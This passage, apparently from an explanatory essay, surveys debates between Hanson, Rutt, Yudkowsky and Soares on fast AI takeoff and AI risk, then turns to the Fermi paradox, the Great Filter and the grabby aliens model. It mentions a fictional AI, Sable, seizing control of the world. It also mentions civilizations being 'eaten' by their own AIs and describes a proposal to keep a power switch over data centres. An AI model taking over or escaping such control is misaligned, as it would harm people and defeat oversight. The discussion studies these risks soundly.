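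In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. The program started from random play, with no human games to learn from, and after three days it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this to show that a fairly simple design could pass through the whole range of human ability very quickly. But Go is one game with fixed rules, and the result doesn't show that the same thing would happen in science or business.

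His side now relies less on foom. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world in about two years without first making itself vastly more intelligent. Soares told Rutt that he considers a fast takeoff likely but not "load bearing" in their argument. He thinks AIs capable of running the world without humans would eventually displace them even if progress were gradual. Hanson's figure of less than 1 percent doesn't cover that possibility.

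### Has progress been sudden?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have been the dominant source of recent gains in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would halve the computing needed for a given result every four to five months. That is fast, but an annual average can't show whether the progress came from a few large discoveries or many small ones.

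The best candidate for a large lump is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Soares described it to Rutt as a small change from earlier work that suddenly let machines talk fluently. But researchers published the design in 2017, and ChatGPT came out five years later, after many groups had added more data, larger computers and better training. Hanson had said that big ideas need this sort of help.

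A takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky described would begin with AI speeding up AI research, and the evidence about that is poor. Anthropic concluded in a February 2026 report that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed the report and found this conclusion inadequately supported. METR judged that the staff survey behind it was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that research could speed up a great deal before AI did all of it.

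Writing code faster doesn't speed up the rest of a researcher's work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered how much Anthropic's coding gains would raise output if that other work were a strict bottleneck. If it takes up half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double output. Kwa's colleagues disagree with some of his assumptions, and the limit would disappear if AI took over the other half as well.

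No company has left its rivals behind, either. In 2024 Rutt told Hanson that Google was losing the AI race because it no longer knew how to invent things. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). Three weeks later it ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google's newest release. Hanson would expect this, since ideas and staff move between companies.

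AI has advanced much faster than Hanson predicted, but not in a single leap by one project. That is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he expected the leap to come after AI could do most AI research by itself. AI companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so public rankings may hide one company's lead.

Hanson's view allows for rapid change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a recap of his position in which he expects a transition within the next few centuries that lasts about a decade, after which the economy may double every few months. A ten-year transition would be far slower than foom, but it would leave governments little time to adapt.

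### Rivals or descendants?

Hanson does not expect humans to stay in charge forever. He told Info-Tech Research Group that people who worry about AI talk as if an alien fleet were on its way to Earth. Evolution has made people suspicious of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. He argues that AIs are literally descendants in Darwin's sense, since they will exist because of humans and inherit features from them. Human culture already passes on traits without genes, so he sees AI as another way to do this.

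He adds that people today would dismay their ancestors just as much. Someone from a few thousand years ago would find that their descendants had dropped their gods and many of their customs. People today still think of those ancestors as their own, and Hanson expects AIs to regard humans the same way.

Hanson also has a harsher explanation for the fear of AI, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (Carlsmith, 2024). Hanson charges that people "other" AIs, treating them as alien and therefore as something to control. He considers this the best single explanation of why people disagree about the risk, and he thinks "hate" is not too strong a word for the attitude. Carlsmith takes the warning about control seriously, because societies have good reasons to distrust anyone who wants to dictate the values of the future. In his next essay, Carlsmith says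 he finds parts of the critique implausible but thinks it points to "a real discomfort".

Calling AIs descendants may change how people feel about being replaced, but the label would fit AIs that killed humans as well as AIs that outlived them. Hanson argues, as he did for ems, that shared laws and markets would protect human property. That protection requires a gradual change in which many AIs keep one another in check, so his calm about descendants depends on his being right about takeoff.

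### Rutt on AI risk

Rutt has become more worried. He recalled in *EP 327* that in a 2009 discussion in San Jose with Yudkowsky, Hanson and a few others, he argued that foom was plausible because human minds are so weak that a machine could easily do better. Ten years later he told Hanson he was unsure. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 231* (2024), he expected AGI in 10 to 20 years and said he had never heard a convincing account of how humanity could survive a foom.

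That is one of several risks he lists. He considers people misusing existing AI a more immediate danger, for instance to build a police state or a biological weapon. He also worries that people will lose skills they hand over to machines, that inequality will grow, and that easily produced machine-written text will make it harder to know what is true. He thinks a "multipolar trap" underlies all of these, in which competitors take risks that none of them wants because each expects the others to.

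He doubts that language models alone will lead to superhuman AI, and considers them one of the less dangerous designs because they don't keep learning as they work. But he told Soares that they might lead to it indirectly. In August 2025 he noticed that the two best models could suddenly reason about scientific theory like a middling doctoral student. If they improved a little more and could also write code, they might discover a better design than their own.

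Soares wants an international treaty that stops the race to superhuman AI and puts any site with more than about eight top-end AI chips under supervision. Rutt tentatively called this a mistake. He thinks companies and governments are competing too hard to agree to it, and that the effort would distract from more achievable goals. He would let development continue but give a "priesthood" control over the power supply of large computing centres, so that it could switch them off in an emergency. Soares thought this even less likely to work. Rutt admitted that it would be almost as hard to agree on as a ban. The priesthood would also have to recognize a dangerous system in time to cut the power, which it might not manage in a fast takeoff.

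## Why does the universe look empty?

The Milky Way is about 10 billion years old, and even slow ships could cross it in about 100 million years. Any species that learned to travel between stars has had plenty of time to reach Earth, but nobody has found a trace of one. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950 where everybody was. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from the "Great Silence", the failure to detect signals from other stars. Most people who search for such signals aren't surprised by the silence, because they have covered so little of the sky.

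On The Jim Rutt Show in 2019, Hanson noted that everything people have seen beyond Earth looks dead. Life on Earth has kept gaining abilities and moving into new environments, so he expects our descendants to use more energy and material and to spread through the solar system and then the galaxy. If life elsewhere did the same, some of it should be visible by now, whether or not it sent signals.

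### The Great Filter

Hanson pictures the path from dead matter to a visible civilization as a series of steps, each with some chance of failure. The chance of completing the whole path is the product of the chances of success at each step. He counts roughly 10^22 planets, none of which seems to have completed it, so he puts the combined odds at worse than 1 in 10^22. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since even at exactly those odds there would be a 37 percent chance that no planet had completed the path.

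In Hanson's example, the steps humans have already passed account for a factor of 10^20, which leaves 10^2 for the steps ahead and gives us a 1 percent chance of getting through them. In the other 99 percent of cases, whatever stopped us would have to leave no survivors who could rebuild, since otherwise it would only delay us. Hanson thinks an ordinary nuclear war would not be enough.

This is why he would be sorry to hear of life on other planets. The empty sky determines the total size of the filter, so if the early steps are easier, the later ones must be harder. Suppose astronomers found that life had begun independently on one planet in a hundred. The origin of life would then account for only a factor of 10^2, and the remaining 10^20 would have to come from later steps, possibly ones humans have not yet reached. Finding more advanced life would be worse, because it would show that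 more of the early steps are easy.

Finding life elsewhere would be evidence that life begins easily only if that life had a separate origin from ours. Our sun formed in a cloud with several hundred other stars, and Hanson thinks material carrying life could have passed between them. Life around one of those stars might therefore share our origin. Astronomers could recognize these sibling stars by their mix of elements.

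Hanson guessed that most of the filter lies in the distant past. Scientists know least about the earliest steps, so those steps could be extremely unlikely without contradicting any evidence. He warned that this explanation was a little too convenient to trust, and that even a small part of the filter still ahead would be a serious danger.

Rutt had a candidate for such an early step. Above a certain rate of copying errors, evolution fails because each generation loses useful information faster than selection can preserve it. Modern cells check and repair their DNA, but that machinery had to evolve in things that lacked it. Hanson answered that pools of chemicals could have favoured some compounds over others long before there were cells. Rutt thought this would have been too slow, but neither man estimated how long it would take.

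### Could AI or a hidden predator be the filter?

Rutt also listed reasons why civilizations might disappear from view after reaching our level. They might communicate by laser, turn inward, or be "eaten" by their own AIs. Hanson rejected the last reason because the AIs would themselves grow and become visible. His answer applies whether or not AI can take off quickly, and it means that an empty sky is little evidence about how dangerous AI is to its makers.

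Hanson assumed that expanding machines would be easy to see, but *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of galaxy-scale energy use does not rule out a quiet expansion by machines. Its predictions favour searches for alien artefacts and faint signs of technology. Hanson's answer would not apply to quiet machines, but Fermi's original question would remain open, since machines that spread through the whole galaxy should have reached the solar system too.

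Even if 99 percent of civilizations turned inward and banned expansion, that would explain a factor of only 10^2 out of 10^22. Rutt pointed out that this would be enough if the other factor of 10^20 lay in the past, but he doubted that a ban could last for cosmic spans of time, since no social order has lasted more than about 1,500 years. Hanson added that if most of a civilization stayed home, one small group with the means and the desire to leave would still be enough to make it visible.

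In the "Dark Forest" scenario, a hidden predator destroys every civilization that reveals itself. Hanson had tried for years to make this scenario work but could not see how such a powerful predator would stay hidden. That makes the scenario doubtful but doesn't disprove it, and he was still wary of sending messages to aliens because humans would almost certainly be among the youngest and weakest civilizations listening. He said the safest way to send a message would be to build a loudspeaker a few hundred light years away and watch what happened to it.

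### Do we live in a simulation?

If we live in a simulation, that would also explain the empty sky, since its makers would not need to include aliens. Hanson and Rutt discussed simulations for 49 minutes in The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 016* (2020), where they also returned to the Fermi paradox.

They were discussing an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, at least one of three things must be true: humans will very probably die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilizations will hardly ever simulate their own history, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

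Hanson finds the simulation argument solid, and in his 2020 post *Sim Argument Confidence* he bet that future people mostly won't choose to simulate us. People today spend very little time on stories and games about ordinary farmers or foragers. World population halves with every thousand years back through the farming era, but he thinks interest in the past falls much faster. One reader objected that people search Google for ancient Rome about as often as for the American Civil War.

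Even with only a faint interest in our century, a vast future civilization might use a tiny share of its resources to simulate more people than ever lived in it. Hanson's argument about cost is stronger. If future minds live near subsistence, as he expects ems to, and a conscious simulated person costs nearly as much to run as one of them, few would pay for such people as entertainment.

Rutt and Hanson both estimated the probability that we live in a simulation, but the show's published notes don't include their figures. Hanson told Horgan that he doubts he is living in one. When Hanson asked his Twitter followers to choose among Bostrom's three options or reject the argument, about a fifth chose the simulation. But when he asked for probabilities instead, the median for the simulation was about 0.1 percent.

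### Why humans seem early

The grabby aliens model came after these conversations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) begins with the question of why humans appeared so soon, which Hanson had not raised with Rutt in 2019. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the sun, some roughly 2,000 times longer. If their planets can support advanced life, most of the time available for it to evolve is still to come.

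The puzzle gets much worse if evolution has to pass through "hard steps", advances so unlikely that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced this idea in 1983. If a planet is habitable for a time *T*, and *n* hard steps would take average times of *a*₁ to *aₙ*, the chance of completing them all is approximately

*T*ⁿ / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *aₙ*)

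The difficulty of the steps affects the size of this chance but not how it grows with time. With six hard steps, doubling the time available multiplies the chance by 2^6, or 64. A planet that lasted ten times as long would be a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since the 1950s, because a cell usually needs six or seven unlikely mutations to become cancerous.

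With *n* = 6, humans would be among the first 1 percent of civilizations if some planets stay habitable for a trillion years. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humans would be among roughly the first 11 percent.

Hanson and colleagues explain why humans seem to have arrived early by proposing a deadline for new civilizations to appear. They call a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it occupies and stops other grabby civilizations from arising there. Once grabby civilizations have filled the universe, no new civilization can arise and see an empty sky, so the later arrivals that would have made humans look early never appear.

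### How the model works

The model has three parameters, and its authors estimate each to within about a factor of four.

| Parameter | Evidence that fixes it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hard steps, *n* | Timing of events in Earth's history | 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12 |
| Birth constant, which sets how often grabby civilizations arise | Today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang | Within about a factor of two |
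| Expansion speed | No alien regions visible in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

Hanson and his co-authors estimate *n*, the number of hard steps, from the timing of life on Earth. On planets that complete every hard step in time, each step takes the same time on average, however difficult it is, and the time left over at the end has the same average length. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which 1.1 billion remain. Dividing 5.4 by 1.1 gives 4.9 equal intervals, or 3.9 steps plus the time left over. Using the roughly 0.4 billion years life took to appear instead gives 12.5 steps. The team takes 6 as a cautious middle value, and applies the power law to whole regions of space as well as to single planets.

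To estimate the birth constant, Hanson and his coauthors treat today's date as a random draw from the dates when grabby civilizations begin. This works even if our descendants never become grabby. They compare this to someone on a strange planet who can judge its gravity by estimating how high they could jump, without jumping.

The speed estimate depends on how much warning an observer would get. Suppose a civilization starts expanding from a billion light years away. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after a billion years. If the civilization expands at half the speed of light, it arrives a billion years after that, and anyone on Earth in the meantime can see it coming. At 90 percent of the speed of light, the warning lasts only about 110 million years. Fast aliens are therefore hard to see, because they have already taken most of the places from which they would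 be visible.

On these estimates, grabby civilizations already occupy 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand as well, they could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Otherwise, the aliens would take roughly twice as long to arrive, or longer.

### What changed after 2019

In 2019, Hanson took the empty sky to mean that no planet in view had produced a visible civilization. In the new model, there may be many such civilizations whose light hasn't reached us. This makes the filter much smaller, though still huge. With the paper's round figures of one grabby civilization per million galaxies and 100 million stars in an average galaxy, about one star in 10^14 would produce a grabby civilization, rather than one in 10^22.

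Rutt had suggested that humans might be the only intelligent species in the universe, and so have a duty to bring it to life, perhaps by sending microbes to other planets. In the grabby aliens model, humans are neither the only intelligent species nor the first. Hanson told Rutt that being the only one would matter far more than being the first, since others would come along if the first destroyed itself.

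How much of the filter lies ahead is unknown, and depends on the ratio of quiet civilizations, which never expand, to grabby ones. With *n* = 6, that ratio would have to exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilization has ever existed in our galaxy. It would have to exceed 10 million for us to expect one there now, if each lasts a million years. The higher the ratio, the less likely a civilization like ours is to expand, so finding quiet neighbours would still be bad news.

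Hanson made the same connection in a letter replying to the astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver, who had argued that we can't infer from life on Earth how likely life is elsewhere. Hanson argued that if civilizations at our level have a decent chance of becoming visible, very few planets in our galaxy can have reached that level, or we would have seen the results.

### Are humans really early?

The astrophysicist David Kipping has a simpler explanation for why we appeared so early. Small red stars are the most common and live longest, so if their planets can't support creatures like us, most of the universe's future is useless to such life. In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that these planets face more obstacles but thought that ocean worlds might avoid many of them.

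Tristan Cook, who rebuilt and extended the model, argued that many hard steps and long-lived planets are difficult to reconcile with how early we appeared. In one of his examples, half of all planets last 5 billion years and half last 100 billion. With six hard steps, the long-lived planets would be 64 million times as likely to produce a civilization, so hardly anyone would find themselves on a planet only 4.5 billion years old, as we do. With one hard step, they would be only 20 times as likely, so our early appearance strongly favours *n* = 1.

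In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that this example leaves out the deadline, which would remove the late civilizations. Cook's main model includes a deadline, but Hanson objected that the model's starting assumptions favour few hard steps and short-lived planets. They also make intelligent life so rare, with a median of one civilization in the observable universe, that there would seldom be enough aliens to create a deadline.

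Hanson is right that a deadline can explain why we appeared when we did, but it may not be the best explanation. If planets around small stars turn out to be uninhabitable and there were only one or two hard steps in our evolution, our timing needs little explanation.

Researchers also disagree about how to reason from the fact that we exist. One common rule favours theories in proportion to how many observers like us they imply. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that this rule favours a universe with many quiet civilizations for each grabby one, where we would be more likely to find neighbours but less likely to expand ourselves.

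### Is the expansion speed plausible?

Kipping complained that nobody could disprove a claim about aliens who move too fast to be seen. Hanson replied that people will learn how fast they can travel long before they meet aliens, first from engineering studies and then from experience. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb argued that such speeds would need unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson pointed to promising designs for travel at 15 percent of the speed of light, and said he had inferred his higher figure from the data.

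The inference holds only if grabby aliens exist and are easy to see. Fifteen percent of light speed is less than a third of the speed the model needs. So if engineers found that nothing could go much faster, the empty sky would be evidence that grabby aliens are rare. The paper allows for one other possibility, that grabby aliens expand more slowly and change their surroundings too subtly for us to have noticed. In that case, astronomers could look for long circular arcs in the sky where occupied space meets empty space.

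Loeb also took the model to mean that humanity has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming grabby. Hanson said this was backwards, because the ratio has to be above 10,000 only if another civilization has existed in our galaxy. If none has, our chances could be high.

### Were there any hard steps?

The broadest challenge comes from Mills and colleagues, who propose in a February 2025 paper in *Science Advances* that there may not have been any hard steps. Carter had reasoned that if intelligent life usually evolved quickly, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet, because nothing obvious would have delayed us. They reply that conditions on Earth caused the delay. Humans need an atmosphere rich in oxygen, for example, and life took a very long time to produce one. On their account, evolution advanced as each new environment became available.

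People usually identify hard steps by looking for events that happened only once, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. Mills and colleagues argue that these events weren't necessarily unlikely. The first species to acquire an ability may keep rivals from developing it, or change the planet so that the ability can't arise again. For example, life filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

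Other origins may also have vanished without a trace. Biologists long thought that complex cells had captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into working parts only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done so separately about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, while the older lineage includes more than 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

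Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps theory, and they grant that the five most popular candidates are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the theory predicts. But if they are right, *n* is zero and extra time no longer multiplies the chance of a civilization. The grabby aliens model would then lose its power law, and humanity's early arrival would be much less puzzling.

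Hanson's reply to Kipping, who holds a similar view, also applies here. If intelligence is almost inevitable on Earth-like planets, and such planets are not extremely rare, it should have arisen in a huge number of places. Almost none of those civilizations can have become visible, so the filter would lie ahead of us. Kipping accepts that expansion may be extremely unlikely, while Hanson thinks the economic and biological pressures to expand are too strong for that.

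Hanson's later work on UFOs is in some tension with this reply. As a reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out, that work considers aliens who share our distant origin and have kept their whole civilization quiet.
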